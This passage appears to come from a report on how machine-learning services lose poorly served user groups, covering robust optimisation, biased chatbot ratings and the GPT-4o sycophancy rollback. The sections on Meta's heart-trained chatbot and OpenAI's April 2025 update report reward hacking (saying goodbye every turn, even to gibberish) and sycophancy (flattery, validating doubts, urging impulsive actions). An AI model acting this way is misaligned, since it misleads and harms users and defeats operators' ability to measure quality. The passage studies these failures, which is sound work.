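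In the last column, the failure rates are the same, but the service always fails 300 people in B and 360 in A and never fails anyone else. The worst mixture then consists mostly of failed users from both groups. Since A has more of them, DRO selects X, as minimizing average loss does. The limit on worst-group loss still holds, but it is too loose to help B. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this looseness for yes-or-no losses. An operator with repeated data on each user could reduce the problem by averaging each person's failures over many interactions before applying DRO. This helps only if failures are shared across the group.

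In the two-cluster simulation, distributionally robust optimization kept the losing group's accuracy at about 80%, and at about 75% when that group made up only 1% of the data. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that no group will fall below the share of users the method is set to protect if the group starts above that share, supplies more than that share of newcomers and its loss stays below a certain ceiling. The ceiling depends on the retention function, which operators rarely know, so they can't easily check that the guarantee applies.

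### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO with human users. They trained ten simple autocomplete systems, which predict the next word from the previous one, on 366,361 tweets that earlier research had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They used two training methods on each of five dialect mixes, in which African-American English made up between 10% and 90% of the tweets.

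Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, retyped ten tweets using an on-screen keyboard with suggestions from one system. Fifty workers tried each system on tweets in each dialect, 1,000 tasks in total. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such suggestions for their own writing, which served as the measure of retention. Hashimoto and colleagues then fed the answers into the retention model and simulated how the user base would change, because running a live service for many rounds would have cost too much.

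DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard American English. Keeping 85% of users each round instead of 70% doubles a group's long-run size, from 3.3 to 6.7 times its number of newcomers per round.

This is decent evidence that training against the worst mixture gives better suggestions for the less common dialect, but much weaker evidence about who would leave. The workers retyped tweets in an assigned dialect, whatever they spoke themselves, and had no service to abandon. They rated their satisfaction with the paid task, not with the suggestions. Their comments also suggest that they valued correct suggestions for slang more than for common words. The training loss doesn't capture that preference, so the gain may partly come from a lucky mismatch between the loss and what workers valued.

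### Noise and the guessed group size

DRO gives extra weight to cases with high loss, whether the loss is high because the system serves a group badly or because somebody recorded the wrong answer. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 5,049 training cases from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. DRO had lower accuracy than ordinary average-loss training, both overall and for the worst-served of four demographic groups, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. After they removed the 1,000 cases that an ordinary model fitted worst, DRO became stable and accurate. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, performance dropped slightly with ordinary training and sharply with DRO.

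Their remedy, DORO, discards a fixed fraction of the highest losses in each batch of training data and applies DRO to the rest. It improved both accuracy and stability. But the operator must guess both the share of bad data and the size of the smallest group, and these guesses can conflict. Suppose a group makes up 2% of users and has by far the highest losses. If the operator discards the worst 5% of cases as noise, the group disappears from training, which DRO is meant to prevent. No loss function can solve this problem without some outside knowledge of which high losses are mistakes. Hashimoto and colleagues similarly note that attackers could create high-loss cases that look just like a neglected minority.

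The guess at the smallest group's size matters even with clean data. A guess that is too high leaves smaller groups outside the guarantee, while one that is too low makes the method guard against mixtures of users that resemble no real group, so training concentrates on a few unusual cases. The two-cluster results changed little for any guess below 50%, but that simulation had only two groups and no wrong labels, so the result is weak evidence about a messier service. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the groups that DRO implicitly protects may differ from those that have historically faced discrimination.

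### Group DRO

An operator who does know the groups can avoid much of this. Group DRO minimises the highest average loss among a list of named groups:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta)]$$

Averaging the loss over each group reduces the damage from a few mislabelled cases. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) keep a weight for each group during training. After every step, they raise the weights of groups with high loss and adjust the model in proportion to the weights. The system needs group labels only during training.

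At first, group DRO hardly worked. One of the tasks was to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which show blond men. A large neural network can memorise all the photographs. It then has almost no training loss in any group, so group DRO has no worst group to favour. Ordinary training and group DRO both reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training photographs and 41.1% on new photographs of the worst group.

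Regularisation stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly, so the training method affects which groups the model fits well. With a strong penalty on large parameters, ordinary training reached only 37.8% accuracy on the rare group, compared with 86.7% for group DRO. Stopping training early had a similar effect. The table gives the results after Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method. "Upweighting" means showing the model equally many examples from every group.

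| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, upweighting | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds and land birds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. An operator who counts every failure equally could reasonably refuse that trade. Upweighting did nearly as well on the two image tasks but slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on the sentence task, where the model seems to have learned the rare group's examples but become less accurate on the others.

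Small groups have a further disadvantage, because a model's accuracy on a few training examples is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. The bird task had only 56 training photographs of water birds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, so that smaller groups get more weight than they would from their training loss alone. In one comparison, this raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. For a service that has been losing a group for years, the adjustment can make better use of the remaining data but can't replace the data that the departed users would have supplied.

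### Fairness rules that drive people away

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that several ordinary fairness rules can make the loop worse. In the paper's model, a decision-maker accepts everyone whose score exceeds a threshold and can set a separate threshold for each group. Without a fairness rule, each group gets the threshold that produces the fewest errors for its own members, regardless of group size.

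One fairness rule, statistical parity, requires the decision-maker to accept the same share of each group. Equal opportunity, as Zhang and colleagues analyse it, requires the same false positive rate, the share of unqualified people who get accepted. Under either rule, raising one threshold means raising the other, so the decision-maker can no longer set each group's threshold to suit that group alone. The pair with the lowest average loss is closer to the larger group's optimum. As that group grows, the thresholds move further towards its optimum and fewer of its members leave, while the other group's error and departures rise. Using a single threshold for everyone has the same effect.

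Zhang and colleagues prove that once the ratio between the groups starts to change, it keeps moving in the same direction. If $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ are the retention rates that the groups eventually reach, the ratio tends towards

$$\frac{n_a}{n_b} \to \frac{b_a}{b_b} \times \frac{1-\pi_b}{1-\pi_a}$$

If two groups gain equal numbers of newcomers, but one retains 90% of its users and the other 80%, the first ends up twice as large as the second. In simulations, one group could come to dominate even when the other had more newcomers.

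Equalised loss, which requires the same error rate for both groups, was the only rule that preserved their proportions. It worked because Zhang and colleagues assumed that people leave in response to errors, so equal error rates mean equal rates of departure. If loan applicants leave because the lender rejects them, whether or not the rejection was a mistake, equalised loss fails too. An operator therefore has to find out why people leave before choosing what to equalise. The rule also shares a weakness with the equity measure for New York's tree inspections. An operator can satisfy it by making the better-served group worse off, which keeps the proportions the same while that group shrinks.

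Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with census records on income. The people in those records were real, but their departures were again simulated.

### Evidence from real users

The loop occurs only if poor service makes people leave and their absence makes the service worse for those who stay. Recent studies have data on each step, but none follows a live service through the whole loop.

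Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Stay or Stray*, using about 410 million interactions from a commercial music platform. They counted a user as lost after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the users who mostly played less popular music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. Users who left had also tended to click on items further down their lists of recommendations, which suggests that the ranking suited them less well. This fits the retention model, but people with unusual tastes may leave for other reasons, and the logs alone can't distinguish those reasons from poor recommendations.

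Shashidhar and colleagues then fitted a model much like the one above to the platform's data and ran it for 100,000 steps, by the end of which the niche listeners had gone. This is a projection and was not observed on the platform. Their theory predicts that one group starts to leave when the favoured group's share of users exceeds a threshold, which depends on how similar the two groups look to the model. In one simulated case the threshold was 35%, so the favoured group drove out the other even though they were equal in size. If the groups look different enough, the system can learn to serve both and neither leaves.

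The threshold also moves as the groups change size. In another simulated case, both groups grew at first, then the trend reversed and one disappeared. An operator who checked retention only in the early months would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how chatbot users react when a language model refuses a request. A model's answers are partly random, so it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical requests, and comparing the two outcomes comes close to an experiment. Kireyev studied requests in public conversation logs that had at least a slight sign of risky content. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

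These figures concern the next message in a conversation, not whether people close their accounts, and some of the refusals were surely right. The variation still matters for the theory, because the stability condition implies that an even mix can last where users barely react to poor service, whereas small differences between groups can grow where users react strongly.

How a system behaves after an error may matter as much as the error. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 students and found that an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor of a student returning the next week. Signs of strain, such as frustration and repeated rewording of a request, predicted leaving. The sample is small, so this is only suggestive, and heavy users may just see more apologies. But the finding casts some doubt on a retention function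 that depends only on the failure rate. People who leave may also come back. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that most groups of new users left quickly, but after a month or more, several DeepSeek models regained some of the users they had lost.

Training data can also lose a group's text while its members are still using the service. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), filters that remove harmful text from training data disproportionately flag text by or about minorities, which can leave a chatbot worse at understanding their dialects. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), language models trained repeatedly on model-written text developed larger demographic disparities before their general abilities had declined much. In one series, the disparities grew while the measure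 of how well the model predicted text improved from 16.1 to 10.6 (lower is better), so an operator watching that measure would have thought the model was improving.

Leaving a service harms users less if a better one is available. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models several services that compete for the same users, who choose partly from habit and partly by quality. If habit decides at least half of the choices, each service ends up fitted to its loyal users and can be arbitrarily bad for everybody else, even when one model could have served everyone well. The service can't improve for people who don't use it because it gets no data from them, and they have no reason to try it.

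Narang and colleagues propose that a service send queries to its competitors' models and train partly on the answers, which gives it information about people who chose another provider. In tests with film ratings, census records and product reviews, this narrowed the gap for services that had lost the users they served badly. The remedy works only if the competitors' answers are good for the missing group, so it won't bring those people back if every provider has lost them.

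## Ratings buttons in chatbots

Most chatbots have a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer, so a dissatisfied user can report a bad answer instead of leaving. A click takes a second, and the operator can see which answer it refers to. But users rate very few answers, and the ones they rate aren't typical.

### Who rates and how often

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measures how often programmers at Google rated answers from Cider Chat, an internal coding assistant. It covers a random sample of 372 people who each made more than 10 requests between 10 March and 11 May 2025. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and about 2% of their 6,300 conversations contained a rating. The sample leaves out light users, and programmers at one company may not behave like the public.

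Users also react in their own words, though not often. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which about 4% contained feedback, much of it as brief as "wrong". Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of every follow-up message to Cider Chat. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, which gave them 13 times as many signals as the buttons did. The classification matched human judgement in 75% of the messages they checked. This is a good way to find failures to investigate, but it still misses people who don't put their irritation in writing. A third of the conversations had no follow-up message to classify.

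There is less evidence on who gives feedback. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, recruiting them through social media, online forums and a paid survey site. They sought people who had given feedback, so the 84% who had used at least one of ChatGPT's feedback features can't be taken as the rate among all users. About 63% of respondents were men, more than three quarters were under 35, and 21% had worked in AI or a related field.

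Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak, at 0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Most demographic groups used the feedback features about equally, although written comments varied somewhat by region. The survey is therefore only modest evidence that feedback comes disproportionately from experienced users. Cooper and Zafiroglu also warn that their respondents were early adopters who don't represent ChatGPT's users, and that people may misremember what they did. Among the 78 respondents who had used none of the features and gave a reason, 35% said they didn't know the option existed, which was the most common reason.

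### What 44% approval can mean

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 80% are good. Users rate 1% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones, and every rating is correct. The operator receives 80 thumbs up from the 8,000 good answers and 100 thumbs down from the 2,000 bad ones. The approval rate is 44% (80 of 180 ratings), even though 80% of the answers were good.

Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because the chance that a rating is absent depends on what the rating would have been. More users wouldn't correct the resulting bias. With a million answers, the operator would have 18,000 ratings and a very precise estimate, but it would still be 44%.

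Let $q$ be the share of good answers, $r_+$ the share of good answers that users rate and $r_-$ the share of bad answers that they rate. With $N$ answers, the expected numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down are

$$U = N\,q\,r_+ \qquad\qquad D = N\,(1-q)\,r_-$$

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many combinations fit the same counts. Each row of the table produces 80 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down.

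| Good answers | Share of good answers rated | Share of bad answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 20% |

The counts alone show only that at least 80 answers were good and at least 100 were bad, so the true quality could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99%. Dividing one equation by the other shows what is missing:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \kappa\,\frac{U}{D} \qquad \text{where } \kappa = \frac{r_-}{r_+}$$

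The operator needs only the ratio $\kappa$ of the two response rates, not the rates themselves. If users are five times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, the ratio of good to bad answers is 5 × 0.8 = 4, so the quality is 80%. If users are equally likely to rate either kind, the quality is 44%.

People's tendency to rate bad answers more often than good ones can also vary by topic or user group, and the operator may then fix the wrong problem. Suppose two groups receive 5,000 answers each. In group A, 80% of answers are good, and people rate 1% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. The operator sees 40 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down, an approval of 44%. In group B, only 60% of answers are good, and people rate 1% of both good and bad answers. The operator sees 30 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, an approval of 60%. Group A looks worse on both approval and thumbs down, although group B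 received twice as many bad answers.

Duplicate reports revealed how readily New Yorkers report a fallen branch, but they usually can't show how readily chatbot users rate an answer, because usually only one person reads it. Ratings are more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot. If the operator assigns users to versions at random and the response rates stay the same, an increase in quality from 80% to 85% raises approval from 44% to 53%. The comparison can mislead if the new version changes how readily people rate, for instance by being friendlier.

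### Assuming a ratio

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to supply the missing information with a Bayesian model. Such a model starts from a prior, a range of plausible values for each unknown, and narrows it with the data. Their software first sorts conversations into topics by the similarity of their wording. For each topic *c* it counts the answers $n_c$, the ratings and the thumbs up, and it estimates a quality $q_c$ and two response rates. The model is hierarchical, which means it assumes that the topics resemble each other to some degree, so a topic with few ratings gets an estimate closer to the overall average. Overall quality weights each topic by its share of all answers, whatever its share of ratings:

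$$Q = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\, q_c$$

The model uses informative priors only for how users respond, not for answer quality. Under these priors, users rate about 7% of good answers (likely range 4% to 11%) and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad answer (likely range 1.4 to 4.6).

Morandi and Viswanathan tested this on UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. They counted answers that scored at least 7 (62.5% of them) as good, then hid the scores and simulated which answers users would rate. In each topic, the simulated users rated between 2% and 12% of good answers and were up to $\kappa_{\max}$ times as likely to rate bad ones. The table gives the error in estimated quality, in percentage points.

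| $\kappa_{\max}$ | Raw ratings | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 points. In the first row, the correction increased the error because the model was based on a difference between good and bad answers that didn't exist. With a $\kappa_{\max}$ of 10 and only vague priors on the response rates, the same model was off by 33 points, so almost all of the improvement came from the priors.

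The result therefore depends on how an operator would choose the priors, which is a weakness of the method. The expected rate of 7% is also the average rate at which the simulated users rated good answers, and nobody running a real chatbot knows that rate. With a $\kappa_{\max}$ of 10, about 4.4% of all answers received a thumbs up, and dividing this by 7% gives 62%, almost exactly the correct result, without any further modelling.

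For real use, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators set both priors from their own counts by provisionally assuming that half of the answers are good. In the example above, this gives an $r_+$ of 1.6% and a $\kappa$ of 1.25. Putting these values back into the equations gives a quality of 50%, as it would with any other counts. They argue that this isn't circular because the priors are wide enough to cover any plausible quality, which they take to be 30% to 70%. But the example's true quality is 80%, and their introduction describes a deployed system with an estimated true quality of 83%. The method may still help to rank topics, provided their response rates are similar.

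The test used only simulated users. They rated 16.7% of answers when $\kappa_{\max}$ was 10, nearly 30 times the share at Google, and never pressed the wrong button. The software also discarded 49% of the prompts because they didn't fit any sufficiently common topic. The discarded prompts could easily include a minority group's unusual requests. In 50 repeated simulations, the model's 95% interval always contained the true quality, but the interval was typically 40 points wide.

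An operator can get a much narrower interval by having people judge a random sample of answers. With 400 answers and a true quality of 80%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, regardless of which users pressed the buttons. A group that makes up 1% of traffic would contribute only about four answers to the sample, so the operator would have to sample that group separately. Judges also can't always tell whether an answer worked for the person who asked.

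### Weighting by propensity

Another correction weights each rating by one divided by its propensity, the probability that a user would have given it. In the example, each thumbs up gets a weight of 100 and each thumbs down a weight of 20. The 80 thumbs up then count as 8,000 and the 100 thumbs down as 2,000, so approval is 80%. Raval's weighting of fraud complaints by area follows the same principle. However, the operator must estimate the propensities. If the estimates depend only on the topic, the weights can't correct for users rating bad answers more often than good ones within a topic. In the simulation by Morandi and Viswanathan, with a $\kappa_{\max}$ of 10, weighting by topic gave an estimated quality of 38%, when the true quality was 62.5%.

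Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, apply a more elaborate version to implicit feedback, such as copying an answer, which users give without being asked. Copying is always positive, so the data contain no thumbs down at all. A user who doesn't copy an answer may dislike it, or may like it and have no reason to copy it. The paper writes this as

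$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the user copies the answer, $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes it, and $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to copy answers they like.

Their method, ImplicitRM, trains two estimators together, one for the probability $q$ that the user likes the answer and one for the propensity $t$. It divides the data into four hidden groups: liked or disliked, by a user disposed to copy or not. A copied answer must belong to the group "liked and disposed to copy". For any other answer, the probability that the user liked it is

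$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{q\,(1-t)}{1-q\,t}$$

Suppose ImplicitRM currently estimates that users like 80% of answers of a given kind. In casual conversation, where users copy perhaps 10% of the answers they like, there is still a 78% chance that the user liked an uncopied answer. For factual questions, where they might copy 90%, the chance falls to 29%. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as labels to update both estimators, then recalculates the probabilities and repeats.

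Wang and colleagues tested this on three public datasets with known preferences, simulating who would copy. The table shows how much of the variation in true preferences each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Plain propensity weighting | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| ImplicitRM | 31% | 52% | 79% |

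Plain weighting did little because it still treated uncopied answers as disliked. ImplicitRM had the highest score on all three datasets, though the best of the other methods came within about 3 to 5 points. Wang and colleagues also prove that its training objective is unbiased, but only if the estimated group probabilities are correct, which the data can't guarantee. The chance of a copy is $q \times t$, so an answer that many people like but few of them copy can have the same copy rate as an answer that few people like but all of them copy. Telling the two apart requires further assumptions about how $q$ and $t$ vary.

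A further limitation for quiet groups is that ImplicitRM estimates the propensity from the text of the prompt and the answer, not from who is asking. If one group copies answers less often than another after asking the same questions, the method treats both groups alike and counts some of the quieter group's silence as dislike.

### Training on hearts

Meta has tried training a chatbot directly on a reaction that users rarely give. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to give it a heart, the "Love" reaction, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this reaction partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot one to two weeks later.

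They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart, counting every answer without one as a negative example. They then trained versions of the chatbot to raise a weighted combination of scores for helpfulness (0.7), safety (0.3) and predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version). In an online test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

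| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A rise of 28% means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 9.7% rise is much less certain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each prompt as independent although one person may have written several. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, but its scores for both got worse.

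People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot version trained with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every turn, including to a user who had typed gibberish. This is an example of reward hacking, where training raises a score without the improvement that the score should measure. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

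Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which already produced many of the hearts in the training data. People who want a factual answer also get the more cheerful chatbot, though they supply few of the reactions that shaped it. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Yet it predicted hearts very well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in hearts from live users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Similarly, New York's reports-only model predicted future reports well but street conditions badly.

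### Why Meta's character chatbots don't train directly on ratings

Researchers at Meta were later more sceptical. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built models to predict hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation. In a small study, the predictions of thumbs up and of continued conversation largely agreed with their main reward model, which they had trained on paid annotators' comparisons of answers. They nonetheless concluded that the models predicting user responses were unsuitable for direct optimisation.

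One reason is that users tend not to rate clarifying questions, even useful ones, and give their thumbs up to the final answer instead. A model trained on ratings therefore favours long answers over asking what the user meant. Users also give many thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues connect this to the flattery OpenAI found in ChatGPT, which it had trained partly on thumbs ratings. The models also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest answer.

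The last reason is the same problem as with groups A and B. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without learning what makes an answer good. Training a chatbot on the model's scores would then favour whatever resembles the uses where people rate generously.

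These observations come from an experienced team, but the report gives no measurements of the size of each bias. It also cites the failure of version 12. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred that version's answers in 70.7% of comparisons, but the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% in the online test. The failure seems to have involved models trained on annotators' comparisons, so it is more a warning against optimizing too heavily for any learned score than evidence against ratings in particular.

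The team kept a smaller role for user signals. It generated several candidate answers to a prompt and selected the best for training, ranking them partly by the predicted chances of a thumbs up and of continued conversation. The main reward came from annotators, who judged answers to prompts sampled from all traffic. The sample could match real traffic in its mix of languages and uses, and no character could supply more than 3% of the conversations. Conversations from users who had never rated anything could therefore enter the training data.

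Annotators' judgements have biases too. The model often answered Hindi speakers in English, and the team found that its reward model favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. After the team collected failures from live conversations and more comparisons in Hindi, the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult test cases. The fault seems to have been fairly easy to fix once the team looked at Hindi speakers separately.

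### What a better feedback form changes

Operators can also try to get more and better feedback. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with eBay to compare the feedback forms of 32 generative AI products and features. They then had 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, assess 12 of these against 11 criteria, such as how easy the form is to find. Common faults were hard-to-find forms, unclear wording and little attention to what users get out of giving feedback. Easier-to-find forms should help people like the ChatGPT survey respondents who didn't know they could give feedback.

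Frik and colleagues also designed a new feedback form for four eBay features and tested it with 13 buyers and sellers. The form is meant to be quick and flexible for users and to give product teams more detail about what went wrong. A thumbs down alone doesn't show whether an answer was false, rude or slow.

Sharma and colleagues have more direct evidence that design affects feedback. Their interviews with 16 regular chatbot users pointed to four barriers to giving feedback, including difficulty checking whether an answer is right and putting a criticism into words. They then built a chatbot interface with six aids to overcome these barriers. Twenty people who used both this interface and ordinary ChatGPT gave more frequent and higher-quality feedback with the aids.

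More feedback does not by itself correct the approval figure. If a new form doubles the response rates for both good and bad answers, the operator in the example gets 160 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, and approval is still 44%. The FTC's redesigned complaint website had a similar limitation, since complaints rose by similar amounts across demographic groups. To correct the figure, a form would have to raise the response rate most among satisfied users and quiet groups. To check this, an operator could show the form after randomly chosen answers and record which groups ignore it.

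## GPT-4o and training for user approval

A better feedback form can show an operator what more of its users think of an answer. But users sometimes approve of answers that harm them, such as a reply that confirms a delusion or encourages a purchase they can't afford. These users are a quiet group because they don't complain about the failures. They may even press thumbs up, and then the operator counts the failure as a success.

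Suppose an operator compares a candid chatbot with a more agreeable version. For 99.8% of users the two are equally good, and these users approve of 80% of the answers from either. The other 0.2% are in a vulnerable state. They approve of 50% of the candid answers, which sometimes contradict them, and 90% of the agreeable ones. If every user rates every answer, overall approval is 79.94% for the candid version and 80.02% for the agreeable one, so the operator picks the agreeable version, which is worse for the vulnerable users. Correcting for missing ratings would not change this choice, because none are missing.

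Switching to worst-group loss doesn't help either if the operator counts disapproval as the loss. The agreeable version still scores better, because it lowers the highest disapproval in any group from 50% to 20%. The operator needs a measure of harm that doesn't come from users' approval.

### The April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a more agreeable version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. Like Meta in its experiment with hearts, OpenAI trains its chatbot on several weighted reward signals. These include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

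The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them).

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A candid answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.7. The candid answer has the higher weighted total if the thumbs signal has less than 25% of the weight. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the scores are the same. OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights or results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

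The update went through four kinds of checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model feels in use | Some testers found it slightly "off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Included no launch test for sycophancy |
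| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

The expert testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of these impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was weak protection because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the new reward signal was meant to raise.

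The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described "subtle changes" that would make the model better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

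OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, that weekend, so the feedback may have helped expose the fault as well as cause it. Many people presumably notice when a chatbot starts flattering everyone, but they would not have seen the flattery if it had reached only a small group who liked it.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This is probably the most useful of the promised changes for users who approve of responses that harm them, because OpenAI could stop a release based on evidence other than user approval. OpenAI also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let interested users test models early and give direct feedback. These volunteers are unlikely to represent people who rarely give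 feedback.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when users come to regret a conversation, but not when the harm is a growing attachment to the chatbot, since those users may remain satisfied for months.

### The protest over GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o from most users' accounts. The removal surprised many users, and complaints filled online forums (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities (BGR, *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade*). He also said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o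 while OpenAI watched usage (quoted in Willison, 2025). By 12 August, GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

The protesters wanted the model back for several reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August. About 13% described practical dependence on GPT-4o, mostly for work, 27% described an emotional attachment, and 6% described both. One user had relied on the model as a partner in a creative business, and others wrote that it calmed them when they were anxious or depressed. Many objected to having no choice. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of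 the rest.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Each post could count towards up to two reasons.

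In both studies, a small number of people wrote most of the collected posts. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, about 10 posts per account. Both studies searched for a protest hashtag, so they show what the protesters thought, not how many GPT-4o users agreed.

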